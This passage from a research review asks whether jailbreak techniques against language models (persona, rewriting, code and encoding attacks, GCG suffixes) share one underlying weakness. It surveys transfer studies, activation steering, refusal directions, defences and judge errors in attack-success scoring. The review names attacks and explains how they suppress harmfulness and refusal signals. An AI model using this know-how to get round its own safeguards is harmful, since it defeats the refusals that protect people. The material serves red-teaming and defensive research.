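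They then asked whether a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it succeeded at least once in ten tries on another. They measured this by the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model had scored higher on the first than a prompt that failed on the second.

To measure how alike two models are, the team used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly in its internal activations. If $G$ and $G'$ are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

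$$m = \frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

Pairs of similar models never showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs transferred well too. Angell and colleagues count 380 pairs, but they list each pair in both directions and average the two, so the data contain 190 distinct results. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large. They form 15 distinct pairs, four of them within a single family.

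An experiment by Angell and colleagues gives some evidence that similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer. In three cases, they trained a student model to imitate the answers that a teacher model from another family gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. In one case, the similarity between student and teacher rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, the prompts that worked well on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, although the student had not been trained on any of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

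The increase may also have happened because the extra refusals made the students harder to jailbreak. If so, only the most powerful prompts would still have worked well on them, and those prompts tend to work on any model.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, and not only gaps in safety training. But their results don't show how many flaws there are or whether these match technique categories. The same prompts would transfer between two similar models whether the models shared one weakness or a dozen. Their data could help answer the question if someone checked whether the 33 strategies tend to work on the same models among the 20 tested, instead of comparing the models with each other.

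### The same weak points, or different ones?

FAR.AI's leaderboard also appears to show that different jailbreaks exploit the same weaknesses. FAR.AI assembled attacks from 67 components, such as personas, encodings and appeals to authority (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. It tested both sets on requests in five areas of severe harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

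In July 2026, no combination succeeded on 75 percent of the requests in any area of harm against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many reached that rate against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the latter two models, the expert's combinations and the random ones had their highest success rates in largely the same pairings of model and area, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found.

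This correlation compares areas of harm and averages over all the techniques. If Grok's safeguards are weaker for cyberattacks than for biology, any reasonable mixture of attacks will show it, however many weaknesses those attacks exploit. The two sets also used the same components, so their results were unlikely to differ much. Ten cells from two models are too few for firm conclusions.

The leaderboard's data on single components are more relevant to techniques. Timm and colleagues estimated each component's effect as the success rate of combinations that include it minus the success rate of those that don't. In the random set, this comes close to a proper experiment because most components were added independently of one another. Of the six techniques the report illustrates, three raised success in both models across the areas of harm and three had mixed effects. So some techniques are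 broadly useful and others depend on the target, but six examples can't show which kind is more common.

Differences between models mattered more in another study. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 jailbreak prompts from online communities, altered each in 71 ways, and tried them on five Claude models and four OpenAI models. Only 12 of the 71 alterations succeeded more than 2 percent of the time in both families. Emotional manipulation and role-play worked best against the newer Claude models, while OpenAI's models were relatively more vulnerable to technical tricks such as encoding.

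The study also compared prompts by source. Prompts from Discord, just over half of which were psychological, succeeded 3.9 percent of the time on Claude and 1.6 percent on OpenAI models. Prompts from GitHub, which were mostly technical, succeeded 0.9 percent of the time on Claude and 1.8 percent on OpenAI models. The Discord prompts therefore did better on Claude, while the GitHub prompts did slightly better on OpenAI models. If this pattern is real, it is consistent with persuasion and encoding being separate weaknesses.

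The evidence for it is weak, though. Only 2.0 percent of all attempts succeeded, and Gasmi and colleagues describe the differences between families as small. The 2 percent threshold also makes transfer look rarer than it is. Attacks on OpenAI models succeeded 1.3 percent of the time on average, so an alteration could work better than usual on them and still fall below the threshold. The paper's figures are also inconsistent: a later table gives success rates of 11 to 17 percent, and the same test statistic, 892.4, appears for three different comparisons. And with only two developers, any difference in their safety training could produce such a pattern.

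### Capability

More capable models might simply resist some attacks better, which would make those attacks correlate even if they had nothing else in common. To check, an analyst can remove the part of a correlation that capability explains. If attacks 1 and 2 have a correlation of $r_{12}$, and their correlations with capability are $r_{1c}$ and $r_{2c}$, the correlation that remains is

$$r_{12\cdot c}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1c}r_{2c}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1c}^2)(1-r_{2c}^2)}}.$$

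Suppose two persuasion attacks correlate at 0.64 and each correlates at −0.8 with capability. The partial correlation between the attacks, controlling for capability, is then zero, because its numerator is 0.64 − (−0.8)(−0.8) = 0.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that capability can matter a great deal. They tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model, using four attacks that imitate human persuasion and conversation. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that refusals to take part would not affect the results. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

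The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's capability approached that of the strongest attacker, then steeply once the target was more capable. A curve based on the target's capability explained 83 percent of the variance in this rate, excluding four early Llama models. Those four were much more robust than their capability predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning.

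Encoding attacks may instead succeed more often as capability rises, at least among weaker models, since a model that can't decode a request can't answer it. This would make the categories look more distinct than they are. If the example above also included two encoding attacks that each had a correlation of +0.8 with capability and no other connection, they would correlate with each other at 0.64 and with the persuasion attacks at −0.64. An analyst would see two separate categories, although capability would explain every correlation.

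Adjusting for capability could also remove some real differences in safety. Safety training may work better on capable models because they understand the rules and the user's intentions better.

### Training data and lineage

Developers also learn from published jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues adapted public prompts instead of copying them because they expected developers to have patched the exact versions. If some developers patch more thoroughly than others, success rates for older attacks can correlate across models. Because the popularity of techniques changes over time, an analyst could attribute this correlation to the attacks' technique when it is due to their publication date.

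A model's lineage is harder to separate from its similarity to other models. Angell and colleagues note that smaller models in a family are often trained on the same data as larger ones or on the larger models' answers. Models related in this way are likely to fail on the same prompts, whether or not those prompts use the same technique.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested how well lineage explains vulnerability. They ran single-message attacks in 11 harm categories, and a set of harmless prompts, on 82 models from 24 providers. They mapped the models by how similarly they responded to one category, and predicted each model's attack success rates in the other categories from its five nearest neighbours. For most categories, this was more accurate than using the average for models from the same provider.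 So a model's behaviour gives information about its vulnerability that can't be inferred from its developer alone.

Responses to the harmless prompts predicted vulnerability about as well as responses to a typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues take this to mean that their method captures a model's "general behavioral posture" more than weaknesses to particular harms. A one-dimensional IRT model with equal discriminations also did well. It predicted a language model's overall success rate from responses to five prompts with an average error of 12.5 percentage points, and adding the map reduced this to 10.8. But the categories weren't interchangeable, because those with similar wording tended to produce similar maps.

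These results fit the strong overlap between harm domains in HarmBench and MultiJail, but they can't be extended to jailbreak techniques. Helm and colleagues sorted their attacks only by the content requested, so averaging within those categories could hide differences between techniques such as role-play and encoding.

### Data for a direct test

Hong and colleagues have published their results as a dataset, PromptSecurity-Eval, which contains 166,200 responses to harmful requests and the judges' verdicts on them. They did not run a factor analysis, but anyone could use the dataset to check whether encoding attacks correlate more strongly with each other than with other kinds of attack.

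With 11 models, the answer would be very uncertain, since a correlation of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.20. There are also more shared attacks (16) than models, so the attacks' correlation matrix is singular and the usual $\chi^2$ measure of fit can't be calculated. Sending more requests would make each success rate more precise but wouldn't increase the number of models.

Hong and colleagues also list larger evaluations, including PandaGuard, with 49 models and 19 attacks, and HarmBench's original comparison, with 32 models and 18 attacks. With 49 independent models, the standard error would fall to about 0.09. That would be enough to distinguish clearly different categories, provided each contains several attacks, but not nearly identical ones. The actual error would be larger because many of the models are probably related.

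## Do different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness inside a model?

Researchers can't tell from success rates alone whether jailbreaks that work on the same models exploit the same weakness. With open models, they can also read the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, change them, and see whether the jailbreak still works.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For every token, each layer updates a list of numbers called activations, typically a few thousand long. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

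To find out how a model represents a property, researchers usually compare prompts that have it with prompts that don't. If the average activations for the two sets are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, the difference $v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is a direction that points from one set to the other. Researchers can add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs (steering), or remove whatever component the activations have along it (ablation):

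$$x' = x + \alpha v \;\text{ (steering)}, \qquad x' = x - (x\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v \;\text{ (ablation)}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for a token, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1.

Jailbreak prompts differ from plain requests in many ways unrelated to why they work, such as usually being longer. If a direction in the model's activations reflects only such a difference, changing it shouldn't affect whether the model complies. Steering and ablation test this by changing the direction, so they can provide evidence of a common cause that correlations can't.

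### A vector from one jailbreak that blocks others

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) started with 25 jailbreak types and 352 harmful requests, and built such a vector for each type that worked well on four open chat models. To build each vector, they took the activations in a middle layer at the end of the prompt, and averaged the difference between each request with the jailbreak and the same request without it.

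They then collected 20 successful attempts of each type and ran them again while subtracting one of the vectors at every token. With 44 of the 52 vectors, the average success rate across all types fell below 5 percent, even though some types looked nothing like the one the vector came from. The vector for GCG, whose suffixes are meaningless to people, blocked every attempt on the three models where the researchers used it. The effect also held between jailbreaks attributed to competing objectives and those attributed to mismatched generalization, the two causes proposed in *Jailbroken*.

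Any disturbance to a model's activations might make a jailbreak fail, so Ball and colleagues also subtracted a random vector of the same length. Between 57 and 71 percent of the attempts still succeeded. Some of the failures were garbled responses, whereas subtracting the jailbreak vectors mostly produced clear refusals.

Some vectors were less effective. A vector from a prompt that asks for a Wikipedia article left 13 percent of attempts successful on one model and 10 percent on another, and a vector from an "evil confidant" persona left 11 percent successful on a third. These exceptions don't follow technique categories, since the persona vector left at most about 1 percent successful on the other three models.

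The shared effect is clear, but it may have a simpler explanation than a shared weakness. The vector for jailbreak type $j$ is $v_j = \mu_j - \mu_0$, where $\mu_0$ is the average for the plain harmful requests. Apart from a change of scale, subtracting it gives

$$x - v_j = x - \mu_j + \mu_0.$$

The term $\mu_0$ is the same for every type. It pushes the activations towards those of a plain harmful request, which the models usually refuse. A vector could therefore block an unrelated jailbreak by making the prompt resemble a plain harmful request again, however the jailbreak had disguised it. The random vector doesn't test this explanation because it doesn't contain $\mu_0$.

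The same term also makes the vectors look alike. Researchers measure the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Most pairs of jailbreak vectors had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6. But suppose that $\mu_j$, $\mu_k$ and $\mu_0$, measured from a common centre, have equal length and are all perpendicular, so that the two jailbreaks have nothing in common. The cosine is still

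$$\cos(\mu_j-\mu_0,\;\mu_k-\mu_0) = \frac{|\mu_0|^2}{2|\mu_0|^2} = 0.5.$$

The experiment also left out multi-turn conversations and the Base64 and ROT13 encodings. Encodings are among the jailbreaks most likely to have their own mechanism, because a model may not recognise the encoded request.

### Predictors that fail on new methods

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the attempt will succeed.

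When the training data included every method, the best probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on three models and at least 70 percent on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on the unseen methods was 41 to 64 percent for four models and 74 to 79 percent for the fifth, Ministral 8B. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of prompts.

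Accuracy can make a probe look worse than it is, though. Suppose a probe gives every failed attempt of a new method a score of 0.7 and every successful one 0.9. It ranks them perfectly, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it predicts that all of them will succeed. The best method on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded 14 percent of the time, and at that rate the probe's accuracy would be only 14 percent. The researchers trained the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures, but the held-out sets were nearly all the same size, which suggests that those sets kept each method's natural success rate.

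An earlier version of the study avoids part of this problem because Kirch, Field and Casper used equal numbers of successes and failures in the held-out sets as well. However, they tested only Gemma 7B. A linear probe was right 93 percent of the time on known methods and 64 percent on unseen ones, while a non-linear probe was right 87 and 59 percent of the time. A badly placed cutoff would still move these accuracies towards 50 percent, so a measure of ranking would be more informative.

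An average over unseen methods also can't show whether the failures follow categories. The methods in the earlier version included AIM and Evil Confidant, which both give the model an amoral persona. If role-play is a single weakness, a probe trained with one of them should do well on the other, even if it does badly on GCG.

Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes didn't capture. Their steering experiment suggests that the methods share something. They used a non-linear probe trained on many methods to change the models' activations on 100 plain harmful requests. Average compliance rose from 21 to 41 percent when they steered towards predicted success, and fell to 5 percent when they steered away from it.

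### Several routes to one final step

The two studies are compatible if different jailbreaks have the same final effect inside the model but produce it in different ways. For example, a model might refuse whenever an internal signal is above 0.5, and plain harmful requests might produce a signal of 0.9. A role-play prompt could lower the signal by 0.6 because it reads like fiction, and a cipher could lower it by 0.6 because the model doesn't recognise the topic. Adding 0.6 back would block both attacks, as in the experiment by Ball and colleagues. But a probe trained on role-play might have learned to detect fiction, which would make it useless for ciphers, as Kirch and colleagues found.

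If this account is right, a developer could stop both attacks by strengthening the final step, without knowing their categories. The categories would matter for fixing the routes only if attacks with the same label took the same route, which neither study tested.

Good evidence supports such a final step for GCG. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They found that the suffixes that worked on new requests mainly pushed activations away from a "refusal direction".

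### One refusal direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a refusal direction, which they computed by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Ablating the direction made models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This suggested that refusal depends on a single direction, which every jailbreak would then have to suppress.

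Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged this by searching for other directions that had the same two effects. They found whole cones of them. A cone consists of every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of $N$ perpendicular directions $b_i$, leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

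Perpendicular directions can still affect each other because later layers mix them, and ablating one often weakened another in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions whose strength didn't change at any layer when they ablated the others, and found several that still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of these together produced more harmful answers than ablating the original direction.

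They also tested whether a prompt can suppress one of these independent directions by training GCG suffixes to do it. The suffixes jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time, which shows that an attacker could exploit a particular direction. But an optimiser found both the direction and the suffixes, so the result doesn't show that role-play and encoding, as people normally use them, suppress different directions.

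*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals given for different reasons. It computed refusal directions for eleven sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, requests with missing information and requests for things a model can't do. Many pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited the law or said it didn't understand.

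Ablation gave a less uniform result. On Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction for any single category reversed at most 14 percent of the refusals of harmful requests, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories reversed 81 percent. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared core of refusal with more specialised features around it. Averaging over many categories may cancel out what is specific to each and give a better estimate of the core.

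The specialised features can also affect refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that, in the same model, ablating features aligned with one category's direction selectively reduced refusals in that category.

So refusal seems to have both a common part and separate parts. But these categories are reasons for refusing, and we can't infer much about the number of jailbreak weaknesses from the number of refusal directions, because prompts could suppress a single direction in a dozen unrelated ways.

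### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model may also recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction appears at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction appears at the tokens between the instruction and the response.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used these two directions to compare three jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Plain harmful requests activated both directions, and harmless requests activated neither. Successful jailbreaks showed three different patterns.

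| Attack | How the prompt works | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

This is direct evidence that different jailbreaks work in different ways inside a model. It also complicates the idea that every jailbreak ends by weakening the refusal direction, because PAIR succeeded while the refusal signal was active. Perhaps the models refuse reliably only when the harmfulness and refusal signals are both strong, or perhaps one direction doesn't capture everything that leads to a refusal. The harmfulness signal returned once the models began writing harmful answers, strongly for DAN and PAIR and moderately for CodeAttack.

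*NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a visual tool for examining jailbreaks, describes a somewhat similar division. An expert using the tool concluded that some families of attack share a failure pathway, while attacks that rewrite instructions, such as TAP, which works much like PAIR, take another. But Chua and colleagues used only one attack of each type, so their patterns could be specific to DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack and might not apply to other persona, rewriting and code attacks.

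### Why a harmfulness detector doesn't predict success

Developers can also use scores based on a model's internal signals to block prompts before the model responds. They usually validate such a score by checking that it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score that does this well also predicts which jailbreaks will succeed.

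One experiment used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, along with a jailbreak version of each. On Llama 3.1 8B, the jailbreaks raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 5 to 27 percent. They also made the harmful requests harder to detect. The probability that a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one fell from 0.94 to 0.80.

Among the 100 harmful requests with a jailbreak, a successful attack scored higher than a failed one only 22 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. With a cutoff meant to block 5 percent of harmless prompts, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded.

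All 100 requests had harmful intent, so a perfect detector of intent would have given them all the same score. The actual score was imperfect, and disguises that lowered a prompt's score may also have made its purpose harder for the model to detect. Even without jailbreaks, the few harmful requests that the model answered tended to have low scores, perhaps because they looked less harmful.

Twenty-seven successes is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared across seven stronger attacks, including GCG and PAIR, where successful attempts scored higher than failed ones about 31 percent of the time. On Mistral, where 70 of the 100 jailbreaks succeeded, the ranking was close to chance.

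A shared drop in harmfulness can explain only part of why jailbreaks succeed. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models they tested, but the types that lowered it most weren't the most successful. On Qwen 1.5 14B, the evil confidant prompt lowered it only slightly and succeeded 97 percent of the time. So a prompt can succeed while the model still represents the request as harmful, as DAN did in Chua and colleagues' comparison.

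Luo and colleagues also trained a predictor on actual outcomes, using the same internal features. It scored successful attacks above failed ones 93 percent of the time, and 88 percent when the test attacks came from a family missing from its training data. It transferred much better than Kirch and colleagues' results would suggest, even though both studies used Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the difference may be that Luo and colleagues measured ranking instead of accuracy. Their attacks were also more alike, since all five families wrapped requests in templates. They don't claim that the result extends to other kinds of attack.

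### Does protection stop at the edge of a category?

Training a model against some attacks and checking which unseen ones it resists is a stronger test than prediction. The cleanest comparison uses the same unseen attack each time and changes only whether the training attacks come from its category or another. Leaving a single attack out of training shows whether protection spreads within its category, while leaving out the whole category shows how much protection comes from training on other categories.

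Chua and colleagues trained their defences on general collections of harmful requests and not on chosen categories of attack, so their experiments don't have this design, but they do show which attacks respond alike to the same defence. HARC trains a model so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests. The researchers compared it with other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, preference training (DPO), which rewards the better of two responses, and circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers.

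The table shows how much each method reduced the success rates of four attacks, as a percentage of the original rate. PAP rewrites requests using persuasion, and DeepInception places them inside layers of fiction. Negative figures mean the attack became more successful.

| Model and defence | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuning | 90 | 94 | 63 | −30 |
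| Llama, DPO | 93 | 94 | 86 | 55 |
| Llama, circuit breakers | 75 | 95 | 79 | 21 |
| Llama, HARC | 87 | 98 | 96 | 17 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 79 | 62 | 86 | −21 |
| Qwen, DPO | 54 | 45 | 75 | 5 |
| Qwen, circuit breakers | 31 | 34 | −2 | 6 |
| Qwen, HARC | 81 | 95 | 98 | 18 |

The defence helped least against CodeAttack in seven of the eight rows, and ordinary fine-tuning made CodeAttack more successful on both models. A general increase in caution can't explain this, because CodeAttack succeeded more often even as fine-tuning raised the share of harmless test requests that the models refused, from 11 to 24 percent on Llama and from 9 to 34 percent on Qwen.

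Chua and colleagues' explanation fits the activations. HARC strengthens signals that are already present, and CodeAttack prompts produce almost none, so the training has little to strengthen. HARC did considerably better on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, where it reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 69 to 24 percent, but it reduced the rates of the other three attacks to below 1 percent.

The evidence for a boundary between persuasion and fiction is much weaker. PAIR and PAP both rewrite a request in ordinary language, and their reductions differ by about 10 percentage points on average. DeepInception differs from them by about 16 and 19 points. Much of that gap comes from circuit breakers on Qwen, which reduced PAIR and PAP by about a third but didn't reduce DeepInception at all. HARC reduced all three by at least 81 percent on both models.

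RepBend, another method in the comparison, reduced the success rates of all four attacks on Qwen to about 3 percent or less. But the model also refused every harmless request in the two tests of over-refusal, so this result isn't evidence either way on whether the attacks share a weakness.

Attacks in ordinary language probably have a good deal in common, while CodeAttack seems to exploit a weakness that many defences miss. CodeAttack was the only code or encoding attack in the comparison, so the results don't show whether others in that category exploit the same weakness.

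## How much of the apparent structure comes from the way success is scored?

Almost all the evidence on jailbreak categories, from benchmark factors to tests of defences, depends on verdicts from automated judges. If a judge's mistakes vary with both the attack and the model, they can produce correlations that look like a shared weakness. Psychologists call this method variance, meaning correlation that comes from how researchers obtained the scores and not from what they measure.

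### How a judge creates a factor, or hides one

Let $\alpha$ be the share of attempts that really succeed. A judge recognises some fraction of these successes, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly counts some fraction of the failures, its false positive rate (FPR). The average measured success rate is then

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50 percent and a judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. If the judge's true and false positive rates are 0.76 and 0.16 on one model and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other, the measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent. Researchers who check a sample of responses by hand can estimate the judge's error rates for each model and solve the equation for $\alpha$, but few jailbreak studies report how well their judge does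 on each model.

Judge errors that are the same for every model have little effect on a factor analysis, because they stretch or shift all the scores for an attack by the same rule and leave its correlations with other attacks unchanged. Errors distort the analysis when models differ in how often they produce the kind of answer that the judge scores incorrectly.

Scoring is likely to create apparent structure when prompts are encoded. A model that can't decode a prompt may refuse or write nonsense, and a rule that only checks for refusal phrases will count the nonsense as a success. Suppose two ciphers each truly succeed 10 percent of the time on each of three models. When an attack fails, model A always refuses, model B writes nonsense half the time and refuses otherwise, and model C always writes nonsense. Under this rule, both ciphers appear to succeed 10 percent of the time on model A,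 55 percent on model B and 100 percent on model C. Their measured success rates correlate perfectly across the models, even though all three models are equally vulnerable.

A similar pattern appears in real data. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks on four models with 200 harmful requests each. Five graduate students judged the responses by majority vote, and seven automated judges also scored them. The table shows the success rates for PAIR, which uses ordinary language, and CodeChameleon, which uses code.

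| Model | PAIR, people | PAIR, string matching | CodeChameleon, people | CodeChameleon, string matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.5% | 47.5% | 9.5% | 88.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.0% | 55.0% | 6.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.0% | 65.0% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.5% | 72.5% | 2.0% | 94.0% |

For PAIR, string matching gives much higher success rates than human raters do but ranks the models in the same order. For CodeChameleon, it exactly reverses the human ranking. Across the four models, the correlation between the two attacks' success rates is −0.94 with human scoring and +0.95 with string matching. Four models are far too few to estimate either correlation, and the middle two are nearly tied on CodeChameleon. Still, switching from human scoring to string matching would change an analyst's conclusion from two opposed vulnerabilities to one shared vulnerability.

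Liu and colleagues suggest that CodeChameleon's code and decryption tasks are too hard for weaker models, which give irrelevant answers without refusing. Such answers would raise the string-matching score, because they contain no refusal, and lower the human score, because the students counted only detailed and correct answers. The human correlation may therefore also partly reflect the models' ability.

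More sophisticated judges also make errors that depend on the attack. On Llama 2, a GPT-4 judge and StrongREJECT, which scores answers against a written rubric, both gave PAIR a success rate of 14.5 percent. But for CodeChameleon, the GPT-4 judge gave 43.0 percent and StrongREJECT gave 8.0 percent.

A judge can hide a factor by giving every model the same score on an attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models and scored the responses in three ways: a search for refusal phrases, a fine-tuned classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's rubric. The classifier gave DeepInception, a fiction-based attack, a success rate of zero on all three models, while Qwen3 gave it 30, 32 and 50 percent. Because the classifier's scores for DeepInception don't vary, they can't correlate with its scores for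 other attacks, so a factor analysis could not group DeepInception with other role-play attacks even if they exploited the same weakness.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the estimates must be accurate (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

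Researchers define the quantity a jailbreak evaluation measures by stating what counts as success, which population of requests it covers, and what the attacker can do, including the number of tries allowed. The published comparison of the best of 392 responses with a single response is incoherent because the two figures measure different quantities.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated that study's experiment on Llama 2, using 49 settings for the randomness of the model's output, to see how much the number of tries mattered. The success rate on a single try stayed at about 20 percent except at the most random settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness.

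Success on a single try and success on the best of many tries depend on different features of a model. Suppose model A always answers 20 percent of the requests and never answers the rest, while model B answers each request 20 percent of the time. On a single try, both have a success rate of 20 percent. On the best of 49 tries, A stays at 20 percent and B reaches almost 100 percent. When several attacks are scored on the best of many tries, their scores may correlate partly because some models give more varied answers than others.

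The number of tries also varies by technique category. Attacks that search for a working prompt usually make many tries, while many encoding attacks make only one. A factor that separates the two groups could reflect only the extra tries.

Repeating a plain request is therefore an important baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times with highly random sampling, and 83 percent of the prompts got at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. In the earlier study that supplied the prompts, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a success rate of 88 percent on the same model, and most were below 60 percent. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges and some of the prompts were not really harmful.

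Taking the best of many tries also amplifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failed responses as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 failed tries is 39.5 percent. A judge that rarely errs on single responses can therefore be unreliable in a study that keeps only the best of many.

Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times, at an ordinary level of randomness. Every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, so the success rate by that measure was 100 percent. It was 80 percent when scored by the classifier and 50 percent when scored by Qwen3. An informal check by hand found usable answers to about 42 percent of the requests. Some of the other "successes" were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Still, Llama 2 had refused all 50 requests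 on the first try, so the usable answers show that repeated tries exposed real failures as well as judging errors.

Changing the search procedure can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request succeeded 64 percent of the time and DeepInception 32 percent. When Nguyen and colleagues limited each attack to five candidate responses, DeepInception rose to 66 percent and the rewriting attack fell to 16 percent. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, which could also explain its drop.

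### One attack with many settings

A named attack doesn't have a single success rate, even with the judge and the target model fixed. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR on Mistral 7B with three templates and one to three rounds of rewriting. The templates tell the attacking model to use role-play, logic or an appeal to authority. Success rates across the nine combinations ranged from 17 to 69 percent.

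The templates correspond to different techniques, so this is a small test of technique against effort. The number of rounds mattered much more than the technique. The three templates scored 38, 34 and 47 percent when averaged over the number of rounds, while one, two and three rounds scored 20, 40 and 59 percent when averaged over the templates.

At three rounds, 88 percent of the requests succeeded with at least one template, compared with 69 percent for the best template alone. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other by reaching different requests. But three unrelated attacks with the same success rates would have reached

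$$1-(1-0.53)(1-0.55)(1-0.69)\approx 93\%$$

of the requests by luck alone. The observed 88 percent is slightly lower, so it doesn't show that role-play and persuasion expose different weaknesses. Running one template three times might have done about as well.

Their second attack, bijection learning, teaches the model a substitution code with examples and then sends the request in that code. Across 36 settings on Mistral 7B, its success rate ranged from 0 to 81 percent and averaged 16 percent. The setting that reached 81 percent left all 26 letters unchanged. When the code changed any letters, the highest rate was 28 percent. An evaluator who scored this encoding attack by its best setting would be reporting results for readable text.

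### What counts as an answer

Judges also disagree because they define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues found the largest gap for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was the highest of the eight attacks when they searched for refusal phrases, at 96.0 percent, and the lowest when Qwen3 judged the responses, at 2.7 percent. When they read Vicuna's 50 final responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

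Across the eight attacks, average success rates scored by Qwen3 correlated at −0.18 with those from the phrase search and −0.67 with those from the classifier, so the disagreement wasn't limited to one case. The order of the models was more stable, since Vicuna was the most vulnerable on average and Llama 2 the least under all three methods. That is somewhat reassuring for factor analysis, which depends on differences between models, but three models are very few, and an average over eight attacks can hide changes in individual attacks.

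The verdict can also depend on what the judge is given besides the response. Hong and colleagues had HarmBench's classifier score the same responses twice, with different descriptions of the harmful behaviour. They used four sets of responses to ABJAttack, which disguises a request as a profile to analyse. Depending on the set, the classifier labelled 83 to 94 percent of the responses harmful when the description was the full attack prompt, and 3 to 18 percent when it was the original request. A GPT judge given only the response labelled 27 to 61 percent harmful.

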